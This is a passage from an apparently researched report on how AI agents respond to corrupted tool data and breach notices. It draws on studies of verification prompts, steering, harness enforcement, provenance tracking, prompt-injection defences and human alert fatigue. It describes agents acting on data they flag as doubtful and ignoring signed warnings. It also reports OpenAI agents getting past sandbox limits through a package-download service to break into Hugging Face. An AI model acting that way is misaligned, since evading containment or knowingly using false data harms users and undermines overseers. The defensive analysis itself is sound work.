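| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

In search and with the sub-agent, "Compare" reduced adoption of false claims the most, but agents also began to doubt sound data. Nearly all of the accuracy lost in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" barely lowered accuracy but reduced adoption somewhat less. "Disclose" helped least, which is disappointing because it asks for what a user would want from an agent in doubt. With this instruction, Muse Glimmer adopted 61.5% of the sub-agent's false claims, up from 49.9%.

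Averages also hide differences between models here. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false arithmetic from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no clear effect on Gemma-4-31B. A second search returned the same false answer, and a second request to the sub-agent returned the identical summary, so an agent could benefit from checking only if it trusted its own knowledge over two matching results. Real agents may face the same problem.

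A sound second check can correct errors caused by bad data. In the small study *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 math problems and secretly falsified at most one tool result in each. Without checking, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%. When the researchers intercepted each agent's first answer and told it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer before resubmitting, both models got every problem right.

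Giving the agents a checking tool and letting them decide whether to use it was much less effective. With an independent reviewer available, Haiku reached 79.3% and Sonnet 80.0%. The agents called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials, and got the right answer in all 7. They also checked in other ways, such as repeating a calculation. When they didn't check at all, they got 6 of 17 problems right.

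The compulsory check reached the agent as a new message late in the task, much as a breach notice would, but without any claim that something was wrong. In one case, Sonnet had asked a tool for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. When the check came, it noted that the answer should be 16, repeated the calculation, got 16 and submitted that. Each model wrongly flagged only one sound result in 31, with no loss of accuracy.

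Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge that several things made recovery easy. The problems were simple enough to do in one's head. The tool was also wrong only once, so agents that repeated the same call got the true answer the second time. This happened in 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory check. A breached database, however, would return the same false account number again. The result is therefore good evidence that a late prompt can make an agent look again, but it only weakly supports the idea that looking again would keep a payment from going to the wrong account.

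### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also tried to change the models themselves, using the search task and three open models. Their results were mostly discouraging.

- Training on examples of successful runs with sound data backfired for GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy with sound data fell by 11 points while its adoption of false data rose by 12. Gemma-4-31B adopted 6 points less but lost 7 points of accuracy.
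- Adding examples in which an agent resisted false data lowered adoption in Qwen3-30B by 4.5 points and raised it in the other two models. All three lost accuracy with sound data, by 2 to 9 points.
- Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models, but by less than 5 points in the best case. It cost up to 1.7 points of accuracy.
- Rewarding correct answers kept accuracy within a point of where it had been, but raised adoption slightly in two of the three models.

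Another method, in which a smaller Gemma model learned from a teacher model, reduced accuracy with sound data from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption still rose slightly. The training sets were small, with 64 examples of resistance and 327 pairs of responses, so a developer with far more data might do better. But the same tendency to accept tool output produces both the good answers and the bad ones, so training still has to teach a model when to accept it, which a few hundred examples evidently don't do.

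Steering changes a model's behavior without training by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. To find the pattern, Yang and colleagues compared the models' activity just after a sound arithmetic result and just after a false one. Simple classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, even in runs where the model had accepted both results. The models' activity therefore differed when a result was false, though the models may not have been able to use that difference.

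Adding a little of the pattern to Qwen3-30B lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false data from 23% to 29%, without reducing accuracy with sound data. At four times the strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with sound data fell from 100% to 10%, and many runs produced no usable answer. In Gemma-4-31B, adding a little of the pattern cut accuracy with false data from 17% to 7%, while subtracting it raised accuracy to as much as 36%. If the pattern simply represented distrust of the tool, subtracting it should have lowered accuracy.

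The financial study, *Sell Me This Stock*, had similar results. Wu and colleagues found internal features in a Gemma model that distinguished inverted risk scores from randomly shuffled ones, but the model's advice didn't reflect the difference. Changing the internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. Asking the model to verify its own advice also failed, because it checked the advice against the same false data.

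### What remains after the data is repaired

If an agent keeps working after the administrator cleans the database, its notes may still contain conclusions it drew from the false records. Wu and colleagues tested something like this by separating the effect of false data in the current turn from the effect of memories formed earlier, while the data was corrupted.

The study's agents carried only a short memory from one turn to the next, covering the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, false data with a clean memory produced as many unsuitable recommendations as the full attack. A corrupted memory with sound data changed the recommendations 49% as much as the full attack did. Repairing the data source alone would therefore seem to leave about half of the change in place.

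That reading is probably too pessimistic. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means identical recommendations, the memory effect was 0.186. But when the researchers ran the same clean session twice on models they reached through commercial services, including Claude, the recommendations differed by 0.174 to 0.230. Much of the apparent memory effect could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that the false data the agent was reading at the time caused most of the harm, and that sound data should remove most of it.

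This may not hold for agents with longer memories. A memory with four fields has no room for a false account number, but in a coding agent like Codex, the false record would stay in the prompt after the repair, along with everything the agent had concluded from it.

Restarting is one remedy. In the mathematics study, agents that restarted after explicitly detecting an error solved all 81 gradable problems. But the false result was gone by the time they restarted, and the tasks were short. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. They also found that something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information from the agent's state.

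None of these studies gave an agent a fact, let the agent use it in later work, and then withdrew it, so they don't show whether an agent that reads "the account number you retrieved at 10:02 is void" would discard the draft payment and summary based on that number as well as the number itself.

### Noticing, believing and acting

An agent may fail to notice that data is bad, notice the problem but still believe the data, or doubt the data and use it anyway. A warning helps much more with some of these failures than with others.

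Agents' failure to notice false data explains a good part of the results. They adopted it more often when it was plausible than when it was absurd, and more often when it was about recent papers than about older ones they might have known. A breach notice is meant to alert agents to false data they would otherwise miss.

An agent's beliefs are harder to judge from outside. In the few turns where Claude detected the inverted risk scores, it accepted the tool's numbers over its own knowledge. This can be reasonable, because scores change and a model's knowledge goes out of date. A trustworthy notice should help here too, by giving the agent a reason to think the tool is wrong.

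Another warning does nothing for an agent that already has the information, so the serious cases are those where agents seem to know the data is bad and carry on anyway. The reasoning of the Qwen models, the bookings in SEAM and the cross-check in the financial study all suggest this failure. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can write down a doubt and then dismiss it, and written reasoning may not be what determines the answer. SEAM provides the best evidence because it doesn't depend on written reasoning alone. The researchers asked agents about the same pages they had acted on, and the agents answered correctly.

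SEAM also suggests that this failure can be reduced, since one sentence from the user prevented most of the harm in general-purpose models. Agents seem to treat what the user says as part of the task and what they read while working as material for completing it. If that's right, a breach notice should work much better in a user or developer message than in a tool return.

### Why a breach notice might do better or worse than a label

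The weak effect of the "Low" label is a poor guide to how agents would respond to a specific warning from a known issuer. The label gave no reason, whereas an issuer can report that someone broke in this morning and could change records. The label also arrived with the data and had no authority of its own. Because every result carried the same label and the prompt required a final answer, an agent that took the label seriously could only rely on its own memory instead. A payments agent can hold the transfer and call the supplier. The trivia questions also had lower stakes, because a wrong answer would not lose anyone money.

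The label had other advantages over a breach notice. It appeared right beside the false data when the agent read it, and the prompt included an instruction to take the label into account. A breach notice may arrive fifty calls before or after the agent looks up the account number.

The sentence that worked so well in SEAM had another advantage because it stated the whole conflict, including both the pregnancy and the water temperature. A notice that "the supplier database was breached this morning" doesn't mention the payment, so to act on it the agent has to remember that the account number came from that database, that it read the number after the break-in, and that the transfer depends on it. The agents in SEAM were bad at combining facts from separate places when nobody did it for them. A notice that says "the account number in the payment you are preparing came from a database that someone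 broke into this morning" would leave the agent much less to work out, but whoever writes it has to know where the number came from.

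## Building the response into the agent's software

The administrator who writes a breach notice may not know which payments the breach affects, but the harness can work this out if it records what each tool call returned. An operator can let the model read the notice and decide what to do, or have the harness block the affected payments regardless of what the model decides.

### Should the model or the harness decide?

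*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues for enforcing security outside the model. An operating system checks each request a program makes to open a file, rather than trusting the program to stay out of files it has no right to open. The paper argues that designers should likewise treat the model as an untrusted component and place a reference monitor between it and everything it can affect. A reference monitor is software that allows or refuses each action according to a written policy. The monitor works regardless of why the model goes wrong. If the payments agent overlooked the notice, or lost it when the harness condensed the conversation, the monitor would still refuse the transfer. Because the policy is written down, the operator can also check it in advance and explain a refusal afterwards.

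*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that informing the model isn't enough. The researchers gave agents tasks that included a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and then made the scanning service fail. In some conditions, the agent could also obtain a signed statement about whether the protection was in place and use a tool to verify the signature. In 68 runs, agents received a valid statement that the protection was not in place and carried on without it. The effect of signed statements varied by model. When the failed service reported only an unknown status, signed statements cut DeepSeek Flash's failures from 6 of 36 runs to none, but GPT-4o mini failed in 12 of 36 runs without them and 13 of 34 with them. These statements resemble an authenticated warning, although they concerned a failed safety check, not a source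 under an attacker's control.

In a separate experiment with 864 runs, Ma and colleagues compared three harnesses. One enforced nothing, one blocked any action that lacked its required protection, and one blocked the action and told the agent how to finish the task safely. All 97 unprotected actions happened in the runs without enforcement, and none happened in the 576 runs with it. As the researchers point out, a correctly built gate should allow no unprotected actions in this test, so the result doesn't show that the gate would cover every route in a real company.

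Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. While the protective services were failing, GPT-4o mini safely finished 9 of 35 tasks when the harness only blocked, and 21 of 33 when it also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same tools in both conditions, so the guidance seems to explain the improvement. However, GPT-4o mini's improvement is statistically uncertain, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly perfectly with blocking alone.

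The main argument for relying on the model's judgement is that a harness can compare names, numbers and labels but can't judge what they mean. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. People write policies with words like "sensitive", while the software receives only a tool call. Suppose the notice reads "someone was in the supplier system overnight, probably just looking at addresses". A model can infer that the account numbers are less likely to be false, but a harness can use that information only if it comes in fixed fields. Rules can also be badly wrong for a particular case. If the laboratory agent's harness blocked every action that relied on the breached results system, it would block the alert about the patient's potassium.

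Enforcement also fails if the agent can get around it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests in July 2026. Their sandbox restricted direct internet connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete checking and says it doesn't prove that outside controls can't contain a capable agent. That seems right, but the incident also shows how easy it is to miss a route. For example, a payments harness might block the supplier database but leave open a reporting dashboard that copies from it.

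The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of the job. Holding a payment takes reliability and little understanding, so it suits the harness. Finding another way to confirm the account number takes more understanding, and a mistake there does less damage while the harness is holding the payment. It therefore makes sense for the harness to stop actions and the model to look for an acceptable way forward. The operator has to write exceptions, such as the potassium alert, into the policy beforehand.

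### The payments example, step by step

Suppose the payments agent read the supplier's record at 10:02 and drafted the transfer at 10:05. The harness gave the record a provenance label, which is a note of the source, the call and the time. It gave the draft the same label because the draft contains the record's account number. At 10:20, the administrator reports that since 08:00 an intruder has been able to change supplier records. A combined design could then work as follows:

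1. The harness receives the notice over its own connection, outside the prompt. It looks for new notices immediately before every irreversible call, since a payment that was acceptable at 10:05 may not be at 10:21.
2. It checks the signature and the issuer's authority. An unverified notice can cause a short pause at most.
3. It matches the notice to the agent's tools. The administrator names a database, but the agent has tools called "look up supplier" and "search invoices". The operator therefore needs an inventory of which tools read from which systems, including systems that hold copies.
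4. It suspends those tools. Any refused call returns the reason, because an agent that gets an unexplained error may simply look for a detour.
5. It searches its labels for everything that came from the supplier records after 08:00. This turns up the record, the draft transfer, and a note in the agent's memory that the supplier has changed banks.
6. It holds any action that depends on those items. Payments continue if the account number matches the bank's own list of past payments.
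7. It tells the model in a developer message. The message identifies the account number from 10:02, explains why the agent can't use it, and mentions that the agent may confirm the account by calling the number in the signed contract.
8. The model makes a new plan and arranges the call. The harness releases the payment when the confirmed number arrives from the phone tool or from an authorised person. The model's own statement that it has checked doesn't count.
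9. The harness records the notice's identifier and who may lift the suspension. The administrator can clear the database, while a finance manager can release a single payment. If neither has acted some hours before the invoice is due, the harness alerts a person.

Several of these parts already exist. Ma and colleagues built a harness that ties each piece of evidence to one version of a file, so a scan result becomes invalid once the file changes. The harness also rechecks permissions when the agent acts. In scripted tests that included payments, it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission.

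Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare other systems that enforce rules outside the model, which is what "out-of-band" means in their title. Their figures come from the systems' own developers:

- Progent checks each tool call against written rules, and operators can add it to an existing agent. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks, it cut successful prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0%.
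- FIDES labels data and checks the labels before sensitive calls.
- CaMeL runs the model's plan through an interpreter that tracks where each value came from. Under attack, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. Operators have to rewrite their agents to use it.

Most such defences do not support steps 3 to 5. Qu and colleagues found that defences for general-purpose agents mostly assume that tools work as described, and do not address the integrity of the tools themselves. An operator would therefore have to add a way to withdraw trust from a previously trusted source in the middle of a task. The nine steps together are an untested design. Researchers have only begun to test enforcement outside the model against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it.

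### Cleaning up what the source left behind

The false account number that the agent read from the database at 10:02 is still in the prompt after the database is suspended at 10:20. It may also be in the agent's memory, a spreadsheet on disk, and an email to the finance team. A later task that opens the spreadsheet would pick up the number without calling the suspended tool.

Provenance labels let the harness find everything the agent built from the record. The harness can replace an item with a marker that gives the model the reason for its removal. It can also recompute an item from a sound source. For example, it could take the supplier's details from Sunday's backup and have the agent draft the transfer again. The invoice total can stay unchanged if it came from another system. Recomputing requires a log of each step and its inputs, which a harness that keeps only the latest results won't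 have.

The prompt is the hardest part to clean, because anything the model wrote after 10:02 may depend on the false number. The harness could restore a saved copy of the conversation from 10:01 and continue from there. This removes everything the model inferred from the record, but it also discards unrelated work done since. The harness must also keep a separate list of completed actions, or the restarted agent may pay another supplier twice. The harness can't label the email to the finance team, so that email needs a correction.

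The closest published system to this is perhaps the one in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which leaves the clean-up to the agent. It uses rules written in ordinary language, each with a trigger, a condition and a remedy. In the paper's example, the trigger is the tool for running Python code, the condition is that someone has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others. After each matching tool call, the agent judges whether the condition holds. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy, abandons the original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

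Those incidents were visible in the agent's surroundings, but a draft payment to a false account looks like any other draft. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of 23 models, suggests that agents do much worse when the damage is hidden. Each model received a copy of a compromised machine's disk, along with the security software's alerts, and had to find the problems and plan the repairs. The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines. An operator would do better to give the agent a list of affected items, drawn from the harness's labels, than to ask the agent to work out the list itself.

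### Where provenance labels fail

Account numbers are easy to trace because an agent has to copy them exactly, so the harness can search earlier tool returns for the same digits and identify which source supplied them. But if the agent reads forty supplier records and a news article, then writes in its notes that several suppliers seem to be leaving the same bank, the harness can't determine which records contributed to that sentence. Narisetty and colleagues make the same point about any monitor that has access only to tool inputs and outputs, since the model reworks the text in between.

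The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes with every source in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label. One lookup in the supplier database at 10:02 would put the database's label on all of the agent's later work, and the quarantine would stop it all. Labelling too little has the opposite effect. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data with a forgotten label as trusted, so the quarantine would miss it.

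Some dependencies don't involve copying. If the database lists one supplier as "on hold" and the agent therefore pays a different one first, the payment depends on the database even though nothing from the database appears in it. A system that tracks only the movement of values will miss this dependency.

The harness could require the model to report where each value in a tool call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and two colleagues, 2026) does this by adding fields to every call. For each argument, the agent lists its sources and states whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. The harness removes these fields before running the tool. The researchers don't fully trust the agent's account, so they combine it with other checks. A classifier compares the call with earlier legitimate runs, a list of known values from trusted sources settles some of the doubtful cases,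 and a second model judges the rest. The system blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

Those tests concerned planted instructions, and a breached database would get past part of this defence. Sequeira and Iqbal classify tools that return the company's own data as trusted, which would presumably include a supplier database. When a notice arrives, the harness would need to reclassify the database and remove its values from the list of known values.

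An operator can reduce the problem by mixing fewer sources. A separate model could read each source and pass on only specific fields, or the harness could withhold the account number and give the agent a placeholder to put in the transfer. Both methods preserve the label, but neither helps when the task is to combine sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring an action's dependence on an input by removing the input and observing whether the action changes. This would take a lot of compute for every action but would be feasible for a few held payments. The harness would have to repeat the test several times, since two identical runs can differ by chance.

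### Software that weighs its sources

This design depends on someone sending a notice. Some researchers have built software that estimates for itself how much to rely on a source, which could help when a notice is missing or too vague to justify a suspension. None of their tests involved breach notices.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received suggestions from an adviser, another model secretly instructed either to help or to mislead them. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of four online listings when one was a scam, or pick the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw. Across six models and 24 tasks, misleading advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

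The researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could tell the two apart but still followed the misleading advice, much as agents in other studies wrote down a doubt and ignored it.

Their "vigilance harness" separates these tasks. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. Another rates the action, without seeing the adviser's argument, and gives the value v. A third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The harness also keeps a running estimate, λ, of the probability that the adviser is helpful. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of such a suggestion from a helpful adviser and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood from a malicious one, and calculates p, the new probability according to Bayes' theorem. It then moves part of the way there:

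new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

Finally, it compares λ with τ, the model's estimated success rate without advice. The agent follows the adviser if λ is higher and otherwise follows its own choice.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7, which is about average for these models. A suggestion rated −0.8 gives p = 0.1 and lowers λ to 0.34, so the agent ignores it. A suggestion rated 0.8 raises λ only to 0.66, so the agent ignores that too. The agent follows a first suggestion only if it is rated about 0.9 or higher.

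Robinson and colleagues found that the harness raised success by 36.4 points under misleading advice but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice. Adding a warning to the system prompt that the recommendation might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 points under misleading advice and lowered it by 15.6 under helpful advice. In the coding task, the warning raised success by only 0.8 points, compared with 22.5 for the harness. A general warning in a privileged channel therefore helped, but less than software that changed how the agent made its decision.

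The vigilance harness wouldn't detect a false account number by itself, because the query that rates the action would classify it as an ordinary payment. A breach notice could supply the missing information by directly lowering λ for the database.

Ratings based on a source's past behaviour have a different weakness, because a malicious tool can behave well until an important call. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test cases around such tools. In one, a search tool works normally until the agent asks it to export results with cross-checking turned off. Their defence, VISTA-Guard, has the agent make three trial calls and counts the warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers in the answers. A small model trained on such cases then uses these counts and the details of the agent's intended call to decide whether to allow it.

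The best version allowed 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge without this training, allowed 22.2% and rejected 80.4%. The history of trial calls was essential; a version that saw only the final call rejected 89% of harmless calls.

On unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard still allowed only 2.4% of harmful calls, but it rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. If one call in a thousand were harmful, only about one in 260 blocked calls would be harmful. The method also works only if the trial calls reveal something. In one case that Yan and colleagues analyse in detail, two of the three trials reported that a checksum had changed. The postmark-mcp package sent email correctly while copying it elsewhere, so ordinary trial calls would probably have given the software nothing to count.

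Comparing several sources can reveal a problem that one source doesn't show, provided the software doesn't just follow the majority. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) asked models to classify network connections as harmless or as a type of attack, using reports from four intrusion detectors, and then had up to three of the detectors report the same false answer. Models that simply read the reports were right in 50% to 72% of cases with one corrupted detector, and in at most 8% with three. Even with no corrupted detectors, one model declined to answer in 63% of the cases where the detectors disagreed, though a fixed rule could resolve almost all of them.

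Zhang's alternative gives each detector an equal vote and ignores its stated confidence, which a corrupted detector can fake. It then compares the leading answers with known examples of each kind of traffic, using raw data that the detectors can't alter. If this check supports the winning answer and the detectors mostly agree, the software accepts the answer without consulting a model. Otherwise, a fixed rule or a model decides or passes the case to a person.

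| Corrupted detectors | Model reading the reports | Checked, fixed rule decides | Checked, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 16–34% | 100% | 89–92% |
| Three | 0–8% | 80–83% | 84–88% |

The fixed rule matched or beat the model until most of the detectors were corrupted. It never adopted a false answer, and its errors with three corrupted detectors were abstentions. The models sometimes misread the check. In an earlier version of the system, they adopted the false answer in 307 cases where the check favoured the true one, and they cited the check as support for the false answer in 88% of their explanations. A harness that confirms an account number should therefore give the agent "confirmed" or "not confirmed" rather than a score for it to interpret.

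The extra work was small on clean traffic, where the software consulted a model for fewer than 1% of connections. It consulted one for 54% of connections when one detector was corrupted, and for all of them when two or more were. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset on which the independent check was perfect by itself.

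Zhang also tested an unreliable check by mislabelling 5% to 30% of its known examples, which lowered the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. When no more than one detector was corrupted, the whole system became about as inaccurate as the check, even when all four detectors were right. Treating the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98% or more in those cases, but did worse when two or more detectors were corrupted. An operator who tests account numbers against the bank's list of past payments should therefore find out how often that list is wrong, and protect it at least as well as the supplier database.

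## False alarms, repeated warnings and silence

Most notices may be wrong even if every one carries a valid signature. Honest issuers make mistakes, and a company that uses many data sources receives the mistaken notices about all of them.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a company's agents use 50 sources and the earlier rates apply daily to each source: a 0.1% chance of compromise, 90% detection and 1% false alarms. Over a year, the company would get about 182 false alarms, or one every two days, and 16 true warnings, or one every 22 days. That is about 11 false alarms for each true warning. About two compromises a year would produce no warning.

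Eighteen breaches a year is a lot for one company, but if breaches were ten times rarer, the ratio would rise to 111 false alarms for each true warning.

If the harness quarantines a source after every warning and the security team takes three days to clear it, each source would be wrongly unavailable about 3% of the time. A task that needs five sources would then be missing at least one about 14% of the time. At these rates, quarantine is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 11 times as much harm after a true warning as it causes after a false one. That may be true of the supplier database, but probably not of a source that the agents use for drafting reports.

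A narrower response costs much less. If the agents make 100 payments a day from the supplier database, a quarantine stops all 100. Phoning only the suppliers with new account numbers would take about two calls, which would cost €400 at the price given earlier.

The company could also ask for stronger evidence before anyone sends a warning. Monitors often give activity a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but also fewer true ones. The table assumes that the scores of sound and compromised sources follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the earlier rates.

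| Daily false alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a year | True warnings a year | Missed breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 182 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 18 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 1.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |

At the highest threshold, a warning is 82% likely to be true, but the company misses more breaches than it hears about.

The same conflict appears in rules for detecting network attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic, which people believe catch more attacks, also caused significantly more work for the staff who review alerts. The researchers reduced the workload at one security centre without losing coverage. They also found that rules caused less work if they limited repeated alerts and distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. Breach notices would benefit from both features. The second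 would help because a failed attempt to break into the supplier database is little reason to doubt its records.

### How people respond to repeated warnings

The largest body of evidence on how people treat security warnings comes from web browsers. A browser checks each secure site's certificate, a signed document that links the site to its public key. If the check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

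*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which 100 people saw such warnings while looking up information. Among participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7, 90% continued past the warning to their bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3. Participants were only slightly more willing to continue to a university library's site, where they had much less to lose. A later laboratory study also found high rates of continuing, but more than 40% of its participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

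People were more careful on their own computers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to users who had agreed to share data. Users continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites used to steal passwords). They continued past 33.0% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

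False alarms may explain part of this pattern. Nearly all the warnings about malware and phishing were correct, while many certificate warnings came from badly configured sites. But false alarms don't explain why Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons, including that Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who left one suspect site and visited another nine times would have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An operator who measures how often an agent heeds warnings should therefore count repeated warnings about the same incident only once.

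Firefox's memory also suggests a way to reduce repeated warnings. If the administrator traces an alert to the nightly backup, the harness could stop passing on alerts caused by that backup. The exception should cover only that backup job and expire, because an intruder could otherwise use it to avoid detection.

Users also seemed to pay less attention to the errors they saw most often. In Chrome, they continued past 81.8% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, and 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. They also decided faster on the untrusted-issuer warnings. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work. The data can't rule out this or other causes.

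### Alert fatigue in security teams

Security staff deal with far more alerts than people browsing the web do. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines the records of a supercomputing centre in Illinois with thousands of servers. In slides, Yang (2024) gives totals of 115 million alerts from one network monitor between 2018 and 2022, and 227 reports of true attacks between 2002 and 2022. Because the periods differ, dividing one total by the other would be misleading. A person could read only a tiny fraction of those alerts.

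Some useless alerts are correct. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, separate false alarms from "benign triggers", which are alarms correctly set off by events the organisation has chosen to ignore, such as the administrator's backup. Better detection wouldn't remove these alarms, because the monitor has already detected what it was designed to detect.

Frequent false alarms may also make people worse at recognising real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a study by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups to judge simulated alarms. Real threats made up 52% of the alarms in one group's training and 12% in the other's. When both groups judged a set of alarms in which 32% were real, the group trained on 52% caught more real threats and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones.

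Security teams have tried to reduce the problem by ranking alerts, a method known as risk-based alerting. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it on eight sets of alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, the number and variety of alerts around the same time on the same machine, and how rarely and irregularly its type occurred. On average, a true alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a false one, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone.

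In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The ranking put 43 of them in the top 10%, while sorting by severity would have put about 29 there. But the top 10% contained about 919 alerts, so a reviewer would still have read about 20 false alerts for each true one.

The variety of alerts was the best single signal. Their number alone also worked fairly well, because attacks tend to cause bursts of alerts.

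Only one of the eight sets included real everyday activity. The researchers measured the ranking but did not test it with reviewers, so its effect on fatigue is unknown. The best version used alerts from both before and after the event, which delays the score by half an hour. Using only the earlier alerts lowered the result from 92% to 75%. A security analyst can wait half an hour for the better score, but a harness about to release an irreversible payment may have to use the worse one or hold the payment.

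### Unheeded alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and 70 million customer records from the American retailer Target, although its security software had detected the intrusion. *Breaking the Target* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2017) reports that on 30 November the thieves installed software to move the stolen data out of the network, and security products from FireEye and Symantec raised alerts. FireEye raised more alerts on 2 December, when the data began to leave. The US Department of Justice contacted Target on 12 December, and the company removed most of the malicious software within three days.

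A press account quoted in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* argues that the first alerts came early enough to prevent the theft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) adds that FireEye and Symantec products had flagged the same server. Combining their alerts might have made the danger clearer. The committee's staff relied on media reports and expert analyses, and wrote before Target had finished its own examination.

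Target's staff did look at the alerts. NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that its team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". FireEye's alert identified the threat only as "malware.binary", and two outside experts thought Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. If that guess is roughly right, setting any one of them aside was an ordinary decision, though in this case it had serious consequences. At Neiman Marcus, another retailer, staff took almost 60,000 alarms for false positives during a breach, according to the blog post *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014).

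FireEye could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had turned that function off. The experts said that most FireEye customers did the same, because the product sometimes flagged harmless data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. When false alarms cause enough disruption, people turn off automatic quarantine, so it can't act when an alarm is real.

The Justice Department's call had a very different effect. The department rarely contacts a retailer about a breach, and it reported suspicious activity with payment cards rather than an unnamed file. The department's authority may have mattered as much as the content of the call, but both would also make a breach notice more effective.

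### Which of these problems agents share

Agents probably don't habituate to warnings the way people do. They don't get tired of them or hurry through the hundredth one, and a new run starts with no memory of earlier runs unless the harness supplies it. Reading 200 notices a year would also take almost no compute.

A similar habit could still develop during a long conversation, where a model that has already dismissed twenty warnings may continue the pattern. It could also develop if a developer trained a model on past runs in which ignoring warnings was nearly always right. No known experiment has tested either possibility with breach notices. Some added skepticism would be justified, since twenty false alarms are good evidence that the issuer's false alarm rate is high. But the agent would be wrong to dismiss the twenty-first notice without reading it, and so miss that it came from the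 administrator and named the record the agent was about to use.

Base rates affect agents as much as people. Reading a warning more carefully doesn't change its 8.3% chance of being true, and every independent check takes time or money. Vague notices are equally unhelpful to agents and people.

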